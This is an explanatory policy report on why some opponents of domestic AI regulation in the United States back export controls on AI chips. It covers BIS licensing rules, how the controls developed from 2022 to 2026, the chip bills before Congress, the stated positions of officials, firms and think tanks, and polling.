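# Why some opponents of AI regulation support export controls on AI chips

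## What do chip export controls restrict, and what do opponents of AI regulation object to?

The United States government's export controls on AI chips restrict which foreign buyers can get the processors used to train and run AI. They mainly target China. Related rules, called tool controls, cover the machines, parts and software needed to make the chips. Since 2022, administrations of both parties have tightened, loosened and rewritten these controls. Over the same period, Americans have separately argued about whether the government should restrict how domestic AI developers build and release their models.

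Opponents of AI regulation are people and organizations that want few or no new domestic rules on AI. Some of them want to keep or tighten the export controls on chips, and others want to scrap the controls. Supporting them is puzzling at first, because an export licence is a form of prior approval, which is what opponents of AI regulation dislike most.

### How an export control works

The legal basis for chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of an annual defence bill. The act covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) quotes the act's aim, which is to restrict exports that could "make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. The Bureau of Industry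 and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. It keeps a Commerce Control List of goods and technologies, and whether a listed item needs a licence depends on why it is controlled and where it is going.

BIS decides not only which exports need a licence but also how it will review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from a refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application without that presumption. The government can therefore open or close a market without changing which exports need a licence, as it did in January 2026.

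Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan to make them, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most of the trade. ECRA also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content. BIS goes further with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made in foreign factories with American technology, software or equipment. BIS used an expanded version of this rule in 2020 against any firm making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS can also write to a single company to tell it that a given item now needs a licence, in what trade lawyers call an "is-informed" letter.

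BIS can do all this quickly because ECRA frees it from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and hear objections first. President Trump's 2025 deregulation order tells agencies to find ten rules to drop for each new one. When BIS changed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026, the notice in the Federal Register (2026) declared the change exempt from that order, on the ground that its main direct benefit was to national security.

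### One sale, from order to decision

If a cloud company in Shanghai orders two thousand of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are powerful but one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, the January 2026 rule governs the sale. Under that rule, the sale depends first on whether the chip is weak enough.

BIS measures a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. According to Nvidia's published figures, it performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, and exchanges data with its memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second. A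 chip above either limit would face the presumption of denial.

Where the chips will be used also matters. The Shanghai company's order gets case-by-case review because the company wants the chips in China. If it wanted them for a data centre it owned in Malaysia, the order would face a presumption of denial.

Nvidia then has to show in its application, under the terms in the Federal Register, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for users in the United States. The total processing power of the H200s it sends to China may not exceed half that of the H200s it has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. Nvidia must confirm that no military or military-intelligence user will get the chips or reach them remotely. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and procedures for screening customers, and list the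 intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. The licence also puts some limits on what the buyer may do with software. Because the buyer here rents out computing power, Nvidia has to verify that the buyer will not pass on the weights of any model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the trained model) to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now processes the application on the timetable set by *Part 750* of its regulations. BIS has nine days to ask for more information, approve, signal a refusal or refer the case to other departments. For a chip like this, the Defense, State and Energy Departments can all review the application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial with reasons. A department that doesn't respond in time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree,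 the chair of an interagency committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting department can then appeal to a more senior committee, next to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the president. It has five days to file each appeal, and the senior committee and the board each have 11 days to decide. These stages add up to the 90 days that the regulation allows for the whole process, but that limit excludes some delays, including time spent on checks on the buyer and delays the applicant has agreed to.

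If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell Nvidia why, as far as secrecy allows, and what changes might lead it to approve. Nvidia has 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS reverses it, and Nvidia then has another 45 days to appeal. If BIS approves, the licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. A false statement makes the licence void from the start, and BIS can also revoke a licence without notice.

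Even with a licence, the chips cannot go straight from Taiwan to Shanghai. They must first pass through an independent laboratory in the United States, which tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia said. Trump had announced that the government would take 25% of the money from such sales, but ECRA forbids fees in connection with export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government therefore collects the 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrive for testing. The Congressional Research Service says it is uncertain whether this is legal under either ECRA or the Constitution, and that the companies best placed to sue may not want to, since they could lose their licences if they won.

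### From the Dutch block to the defence bill

The controls first restricted the tools used to make chips. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship one of these machines to China, and Chinese factories have been without them since.

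The broad American controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the rule as a response to national security concerns. A few weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should hold "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the measures together blocked the chips, the software and machines for making them, and the components for building those machines.

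Many of the later changes closed gaps in the 2022 rule, which restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said of redesigns like these, "I'm going to control it the very next day." In October 2023 BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one for performance density, which is processing power divided by the area of the chip. By CSIS's account, it also lowered the threshold for processing power from 4,800 to 1,600. BIS extended licence requirements to 43 more countries to stop chips reaching China through third parties. The Dutch had agreed that March to limit exports of some older lithography machines as well, but in September Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the controls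 were meant to permit.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, and applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. Until then, American toolmakers could supply some Chinese factories from their plants abroad. BIS also added 140 companies to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for goods others can buy freely.

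The Biden administration published the broadest version of the policy on 15 January 2025, in its last week, and it never took full effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, China and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial, and most countries fell in between, with a cap on the computing power they could buy. The rule also put AI models on the control list for the first time. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, it covered the weights of "closed" models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if they were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would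 not enforce the rule.

US policy on chip sales to China tightened and then loosened in 2025. In April BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, a chip the company had designed to fall just under the earlier limits. In August BIS approved H20 sales on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the chip. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to China, which led to the January 2026 rule.

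A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often still rent one over the internet, in a data centre in a third country. The controls did not stop this because, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already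 serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers there.

The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its entry for model weights. The control list therefore no longer has a general category for AI models, although in June 2026 the government had used export controls against models from Anthropic, an American developer.

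So far almost all of this is executive policy, which later officials can reverse, but Congress is now close to writing part of it into statute. Legislators have been trying to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, since July 2026, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support, for the first time according to the Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The sponsors needed no further approvals after his, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 4 December the final text was still to come, so the details could change and nothing was yet law.

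The three bills, as Faisal describes them, cover different areas. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, target remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their rules with American ones. It would also require ASML and other companies to seek US permission to service restricted machines in China.

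The Chip Security Act would require a way to tell where exported chips have gone. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement. Periodic inspections of the buyer's premises would be one acceptable way to meet it.

Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 chips that the government licensed for sale to China, according to Faisal, and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, even though it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced products.

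### Permission before, or remedy after

Opponents of AI regulation most often appeal to permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be allowed to build and release new technology by default. Under this principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to justify the restriction, and the law deals with harms once they appear. The phrase comes from the early internet, where a programmer could launch a search engine or a shop without asking a telephone company or a regulator. The policy analyst Adam Thierer gave the principle its best-known form in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014).

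Thierer contrasted this with the precautionary principle, under which a technology stays restricted until someone shows that it is acceptably safe. A milder form of the principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. It says only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Someone who accepts this form can still let most products onto the market untested. Opponents of AI regulation usually mean the stronger form, which puts the burden of proof on the inventor, as American law does with new medicines.

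The two principles reflect a practical choice about when rules apply. A rule can apply before any harm, through licences, mandatory tests or design standards, or afterwards, through lawsuits, fines and prosecutions for fraud or discrimination. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability after the fact works well when the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator could. It also costs little to administer, because courts act only when something has gone wrong. It works badly when those responsible could not pay for the damage, or when victims are unlikely to trace it to them and sue. Much of the case for permissionless innovation in AI rests on the judgment that liability suits most AI harms, since a biased hiring tool or a defamatory chatbot has an identifiable owner with money. Another argument is that regulators lean towards refusal, because people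 complain when a wrongly approved product injures them, but nobody knows what they have missed when a regulator wrongly blocks one.

In these terms, an export licence is precautionary. The seller must wait, document its customer's intentions and accept an official's decision, all before anyone has come to harm. Under a presumption of denial, the default decision is refusal. Unlike domestic AI regulation, an export licence restricts sales to particular foreign buyers and leaves American developers free to train and release what they like. Many defenders of permissionless innovation also accept prior restriction at home for some catastrophic or irreversible harms.

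### What opponents of AI regulation resist in practice

Licensing frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, is the proposal that conflicts most directly with permissionless innovation. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that an agency should license AI systems above some level of capability, and that September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in a legislative framework. Opponents replied that officials would be judging software whose uses nobody could list in advance, and that licensing would protect companies already large enough to handle the paperwork from competitors.

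Most actual bills have been less strict, letting developers release a model without approval but imposing duties on them first. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to write and follow safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then signed a less demanding law, SB 53, the next year, which makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Opponents object to such rules partly because of the cost and partly because they target developers. They would rather punish the person who misuses a model than its maker, who often cannot foresee the misuse. The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone may download, also cannot shut down the copies.

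Opponents also object to the number of legislatures involved. State lawmakers introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to insurance. A developer that offers one model nationwide has to satisfy every state, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for the country. Opponents favour preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Much of the dispute is about whether preemption should replace state rules with a federal standard or simply forbid the states to act and put nothing in their place. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year halt to the enforcement of most state AI laws, with no federal standard attached, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

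Trump tried another route that December, three days after announcing the H200 sales. He signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told White House advisers to draft a preemption bill. The order could not override any state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law already overrides the state law.

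## Which opponents of AI regulation support chip controls, and which do not?

Only a few opponents of AI regulation have clearly supported chip controls in their own documents. The clearest examples are the Trump administration's statements and OpenAI's proposals, both from 2025. The free-market think tanks that argue most consistently against AI regulation mostly criticize chip controls too. Many Republicans in Congress vote for chip controls, but it is hard to tell from their votes what they think of AI regulation.

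### The Trump administration and its advisers

In a speech at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". According to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025), he also promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". He didn't name any chips or specific limits, so the speech shows support for chip controls only in principle. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a vision of permissionless innovation but didn't mention the promise about chips.

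The administration went into more detail that July in its AI Action Plan, which is included in AGORA's database of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration instructed agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Agencies that fund AI projects were also to consider how heavily a state regulates AI before giving it money, although the administration accepted that states could pass "prudent" laws. Developers would still decide whether to release their models with open weights.

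The same plan included export controls, but it treated chips and chipmaking tools differently. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that the administration wanted ways to verify where exported chips are, and closer monitoring of buyers in countries where diversion is likely. These measures would enforce existing limits on chips, whereas for tools the administration wanted new limits. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) quotes its complaint that the United States and its allies do "not control many of the component sub-systems" of chipmaking machines. The plan did not specify how powerful a chip China could buy, and the administration later approved sales of the H20 and H200.

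The administration's position on domestic rules has also shifted. By May 2026, White House officials had said Trump was considering government tests of advanced models before their release, according to a question in the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants more AI safeguards. The Action Plan is therefore good evidence of what the administration wanted in July 2025 but weaker evidence of what it wants now.

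Dean Ball helped draft the plan as a White House adviser and later became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank. He opposed California's SB 1047 and has favoured a federal law that would override state AI rules while requiring some transparency from the largest developers. In *Export Control Loopholes*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that November, Ball (2025) asked for wider controls on chipmaking tools, using the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy with allies failed. He set aside the dispute over chip controls but warned that they could drive away the software developers worldwide on whom Nvidia's and AMD's lead depends. He clearly supports tool controls, but his view of chip controls isn't clear from the testimony.

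Ball also told the subcommittee that he was speaking for himself, not for FAI. Samuel Hammond, FAI's chief economist, has argued publicly for strict chip controls, but that doesn't show that FAI supports them either.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until some time before May 2026, opposed both AI regulation and the main chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act. He summed up his view of oversight as "We've got to let the private sector cook." In January 2026, he endorsed a social media post complaining that the act would limit the president's discretion over chip sales, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The complaint was partly about Congress making the decision, so his endorsement does not show that Sacks opposed every limit on chips. Ball counted him among the senior officials who had recognized the threat from the older Dutch lithography machines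 that China uses to make AI chips.

### Companies and investors

Before writing the Action Plan, the White House asked the public for proposals. OpenAI's reply, in March 2025, is the clearest example of a company asking for both lighter regulation and export controls. Sam Altman had suggested licensing to the Senate two years earlier. The company now proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare developers from state AI laws. It also wanted to revise the Biden administration's diffusion rule but keep its tiers of countries. Friendly countries would get easier access to American AI, and China would stay in a tier without access to American models or chips.

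The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) replied to the same request. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, a summary of the reply, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) ask the government to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate model development. They point out that the law forbids using a computer to hurt someone but doesn't dictate how to build one. They also want the federal government, not the states, to lead in regulating the market for AI models, and they want it to support open-source models.

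The summary refers repeatedly to competition with China and uses it as a reason to avoid burdens on American start-ups. It contains no request for chip controls and no mention of tool controls. Andreessen Horowitz discussed chip controls on its podcast in September 2025, but a podcast conversation doesn't commit the firm to a policy. On this evidence, the firm clearly opposes regulating AI developers and has no established position on chip controls.

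### Think tanks and advocacy groups

Adam Thierer of R Street opposes state AI regulation and is also critical of chip controls. ARI (2025) cites a May 2025 article in which he and Kevin Frazier urged Congress to "get serious about preemption".

The libertarian Cato Institute, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which promotes technology-led growth, and Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, also oppose AI regulation and criticize chip controls. They mainly object that the controls cost American firms sales and give Chinese firms a reason to build substitutes. Critics here include both scholars who want to abolish the controls and those who want fewer controls, agreed with allies.

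Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, has argued against state AI laws, but his work on domestic policy doesn't show what he thinks about selling chips to China. *Mandate for Leadership*, the conservative Heritage Foundation's 2023 policy book, included a chapter calling for tighter controls on technology exports to China. That chapter was about technology in general and took no position on regulating American AI developers.

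The table gives each actor's position as of the date shown. "Not established" means the evidence does not settle the actor's view, not that the actor is neutral.

| Actor | Regulating AI developers | Chip controls | Tool controls | Controls on models | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Opposes "excessive" regulation | Supports in principle | Not established | Promises to protect American AI; no details | Feb 2025 |
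| AI Action Plan | Wants fewer rules; accepts "prudent" state laws | Wants stronger enforcement | Wants new controls | Leaves release to developers | July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Wants voluntary oversight and relief from state laws | Supports, with a revised diffusion rule | Not established | Would deny China access | Mar 2025 |
| David Sacks | Opposes | Opposed the AI Overwatch Act | Recognized the threat from Dutch machines, according to Ball | Not established | Nov 2025 to May 2026 |
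| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposes rules on model development | Silent in its summary | Silent in its summary | Supports open-source models; silent on exports | Mar 2025 |
| Dean Ball | Favours preemption with transparency duties | Notes costs; takes no side | Wants wider controls | Not covered in his testimony | Nov 2025 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Not established as an institution | Supported by its chief economist | Not established as an institution | Not established | 2025 |
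| Adam Thierer, R Street | Opposes | Critical | Not established | Not established | 2025 |
| Neil Chilson, Abundance Institute | Opposes | Not established | Not established | Not established | 2025 |
| Cato Institute | Opposes | Critical | Not established | Not established | 2025 |
| ITIF | Wants light, national rules | Critical | Not established | Not established | 2025 |
| Americans for Tax Reform | Opposes | Critical | Not established | Not established | 2025 |
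| Heritage Foundation | Not established | Supports tighter technology controls in general | Not established | Not established | 2023 |
| Senator Jim Banks | Not established | Sponsors chip bills | Supports the MATCH Act | Not established | 2025–26 |
| Senator Tom Cotton | Not established | Sponsors chip bills | Not established | Not established | 2025–26 |

The table gives some support to the idea that tool controls are more widely acceptable than chip controls. Ball asked for tool controls but not chip controls. Sacks fought a chip bill but took the Dutch machines seriously, although recognizing a threat is not the same as backing a particular rule. The Action Plan was also more ambitious on tools. However, all three cases come from people in or close to one administration, and most of the think tanks' views on tools aren't established. In Congress, the chip and tool bills have the same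 champions. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted on his website, describes Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren as leading the push to put all of them in the defence bill. It also reports significant opposition from the technology industry to all three, including the tool bill.

### What sponsorship and votes show in Congress

The Senate sponsors of chip bills are not mostly people who want to stop states regulating AI, as we would expect if support for chip controls usually came with opposition to AI regulation. When Banks introduced the AI Overwatch Act in spring 2026, his co-sponsors were two Republicans, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, and three Democrats, Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto and Jeanne Shaheen (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

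Ted Cruz, who led the Senate campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, was not on that list. Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson, the Republicans who, according to Fox News, joined forces to block the moratorium, were not on it either. Hawley has put forward his own bill to cut AI trade with China, and he is one of the senators who proposed licensing AI developers in the US. Some of the strongest congressional support for controls on China therefore comes from people who want more AI regulation.

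In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the tax and spending bill that contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Brian Mast, who later wrote the House version of the AI Overwatch Act, voted for the bill, as did most of the Republicans who went on to co-sponsor his act. One exception was Warren Davidson of Ohio, whom PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists as a co-sponsor.

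Most of these House Republicans have sponsored chip controls and voted for a bill that included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but their votes don't necessarily show that they oppose such regulation. The moratorium was a small part of a large tax and spending bill, which Republicans had many other reasons to support. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted against it if she had.

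The lopsided votes are also weak evidence of what senators wanted. Cruz was among the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium, but he did so because he had clearly lost, and his vote doesn't show that he had stopped wanting preemption. In the autumn of 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill by 77 to 20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. The bill included Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China. But senators were voting on the whole bill, and negotiators later removed the chip provision, which Nvidia had opposed.

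The House Foreign Affairs Committee took a more direct vote in January 2026, approving the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2. Members who voted for it disagreed about its purpose. Mast said it reinforced Trump's existing limits. Davidson likewise described it as carrying out Trump's plan, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said he would have preferred to ban H200 sales, which Trump had just allowed. Another Democrat proposed a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security, but the committee rejected it along party lines.

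The two Republicans who voted no, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, did not explain their votes at the meeting. A third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted "present." He said that the bill would put Congress in the position of a regulator and that "Congress is not a good regulator," an argument familiar from the debate over domestic AI rules.

Nearly all of the committee's Republicans who oppose AI regulation, whichever members those are, were willing to vote for a chip bill. The vote cannot show that opposing regulation makes a member more likely to support chip controls, because almost everyone voted the same way, including Democrats who want more regulation. Members of a foreign affairs committee may also care more about China than their colleagues do. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had taken no position on the bill at that point.

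Positions on preemption have also become a less reliable guide to who opposes AI regulation. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a draft, produced in June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, that would override state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working that September on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A senator could support the Senate draft because it replaces state rules or because it creates much stronger federal ones.

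### What voters think

Polls by several organizations find more support than opposition for chip controls, and more among Republicans than Democrats. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger AI safeguards, surveyed 1,023 likely voters about the three bills now before Congress. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) gives these levels of support:

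| Bill | All voters | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act (chips) | 66% | 72% | 63% | 61% |
| MATCH Act (tools) | 63% | 77% | 59% | 50% |
| Chip Security Act (tracking chips) | 60% | 68% | 57% | 54% |

Republicans liked the tool bill best, but they preferred it to the AI Overwatch Act by only five points, a small gap for a subgroup in a poll this size. Voters as a whole slightly preferred the AI Overwatch Act, so the poll does not show that tool controls are more popular.

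The level of opposition depends heavily on the question. Only 13% of the institute's respondents opposed the AI Overwatch Act, which the institute described as strengthening congressional oversight of exports. The Reagan Institute, a foreign policy organization, asked a blunter question in its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), "fielded in the days after the midterms". A majority, 57%, wanted the government to strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, while 36% were opposed, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

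Republican voters are also much more supportive of AI regulation than the party's best-known opponents of it. In ARI's May 2026 poll of 750 Republican voters, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced AI systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. Asked to choose between Sacks's remark about letting the private sector "cook" and a promise by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to keep things safe, only 12% chose Sacks's.

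ARI wants more AI safeguards, and some of its questions offered few choices to people who disagree. One asked whether the government should review AI systems as it reviews new medicines or approve them before release, and the only other answer was "neither." The question about testing was fairer because it offered a voluntary option and an option with no standards.

Poll results are closer when voters have to choose between regulation and staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if it might make the United States lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely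 to prioritize the lead. Neither question measures what the same people think about selling chips.

None of these polls reports how many people oppose AI regulation and also support chip controls, but two of them can be combined to set rough limits. In ARI's poll, 29% of Republican voters did not want mandatory testing. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans supported the AI Overwatch Act. If both figures held for the same group, between 1% and 29% of that group would hold both views. The minimum is 1% because 29 and 72 add up to 101. These limits are approximate because the polls used different samples, and they are too wide to show whether almost none or all of the Republicans who reject mandatory testing support chip controls.

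### How common the combination is

Three of the fifteen entries in the table of positions clearly oppose AI regulation and support chip controls: Vance's speech, the Action Plan and OpenAI's proposals. The first two come from the same administration, which has since allowed sales of more powerful chips. Ball belongs with these three only if tool controls count as chip controls. Five entries oppose AI regulation or want it kept light, and also criticize chip controls or oppose the main chip bill. Four of those five are think tanks, advocacy groups or people who work for them. The other six entries lack a position on AI regulation, chip controls or both.

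Opposing AI regulation while supporting chip controls therefore seems uncommon among professional advocates of free markets, though this list is hand-picked and a few more documents could change that. The combination is probably much more common among Republican politicians, since most have at some point voted for a bill containing preemption and few openly oppose chip controls. It is much less certain how many of them sincerely hold both views. Among Republican voters, the combination is likely a minority position, mainly because so few of them oppose mandatory testing of advanced AI.

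## What reasons do supporters give, and do interests explain the position better?

People who hold both positions generally deny that they conflict. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that June, said that light regulation at home does not mean exporting strategic technology to adversaries. "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union," he added. Feith, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, wants the United States to innovate at home, sell freely to allies, and deny China chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools. He said little about which domestic rules he would drop, so his testimony explains support for export controls better than support for deregulation.

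### Staying ahead of China

The most common argument is about how far US AI capability exceeds China's. The United States can widen this lead by speeding up its own developers, which lighter regulation is supposed to do, or by slowing down China's, which export controls are supposed to do. Someone who cares most about the lead therefore has a reason to want both policies.

Feith thinks the AI contest with China will probably depend on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. He grants that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to mobilize resources, but says it has less compute and worse chips than the United States and its allies. He wants the United States to lead because of what governments could do with AI. He points to Israel's strikes on individual Iranian leaders in 2025, and to how easily a state could track its own citizens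 through their voices, purchases and medical records.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10.

| | US | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Deregulation adds 20 US units | 120 | 10 | 12 | 110 |
| China buys 40 newly made units | 100 | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| China buys 40 units out of US supply | 60 | 50 | 1.2 | 10 |

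Deregulation could add compute, for example by letting companies get permits for data centres and power plants sooner. But selling 40 units to China lowers the ratio far more than deregulation raises it, because China starts with so little. Once China has 50 units, the United States needs 500 to get back to a ratio of 10, so deregulation would have to add 400, twenty times as many as in the example.

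The same numbers support deregulation much less strongly than they support chip controls. If strict domestic rules left the United States with 20 fewer units, the ratio would fall from 10 to 8, still four times the ratio after the sale of newly made chips. Someone who cared only about the lead could therefore accept fairly burdensome regulation at home as long as the chip controls stayed in place. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants tight controls on both domestic AI and chip exports.

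The conclusion also depends heavily on measuring the lead as a ratio. If the difference matters instead, 40 more units for the United States would fully make up for 40 sold to China. For some purposes, only China's total matters. Running a surveillance system or a hacking campaign might take China 30 units, however many the United States has.

The example assumes that more compute brings proportionally better AI, and that China gets nothing if the United States refuses to sell. But Chinese companies can buy chips from Huawei, rent them abroad or smuggle them in. If Chinese factories made 30 extra units because the United States refused to sell, China would have 40 and the ratio would be 2.5, hardly better than after the sale.

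The worst result, 60 to 50, arises only if China's chips come out of American supply, which is likely when factories are already making all they can. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, accept that Chinese demand may then raise prices without raising output. But they argue that over a longer period a bigger market leads companies to invest more in production and research, which would add chips to the American side that the example leaves out. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales is meant to prevent the worst case by requiring Nvidia to show that it is not taking capacity from American customers. It still lets China have up to half as much H200 processing power as American customers, a ratio of 2 to 1 for that chip.

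Nvidia's chief executive accepts part of the argument. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, prepared for the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Huang (2026) says America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Even a lead of 60 chips to 50 would satisfy the second condition. Huang wants the United States to be ahead, but only Feith's aim of being far ahead clearly requires refusing to sell.

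### Defence as a job for a small state

People who want a small government usually still want it to defend the country. At the same hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called national security the "one preeminent function of government" and praised innovators in a free market for lifting up their communities (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). On this view, export licences are part of national defence, while a state law on hiring software is interference that a limited government should avoid.

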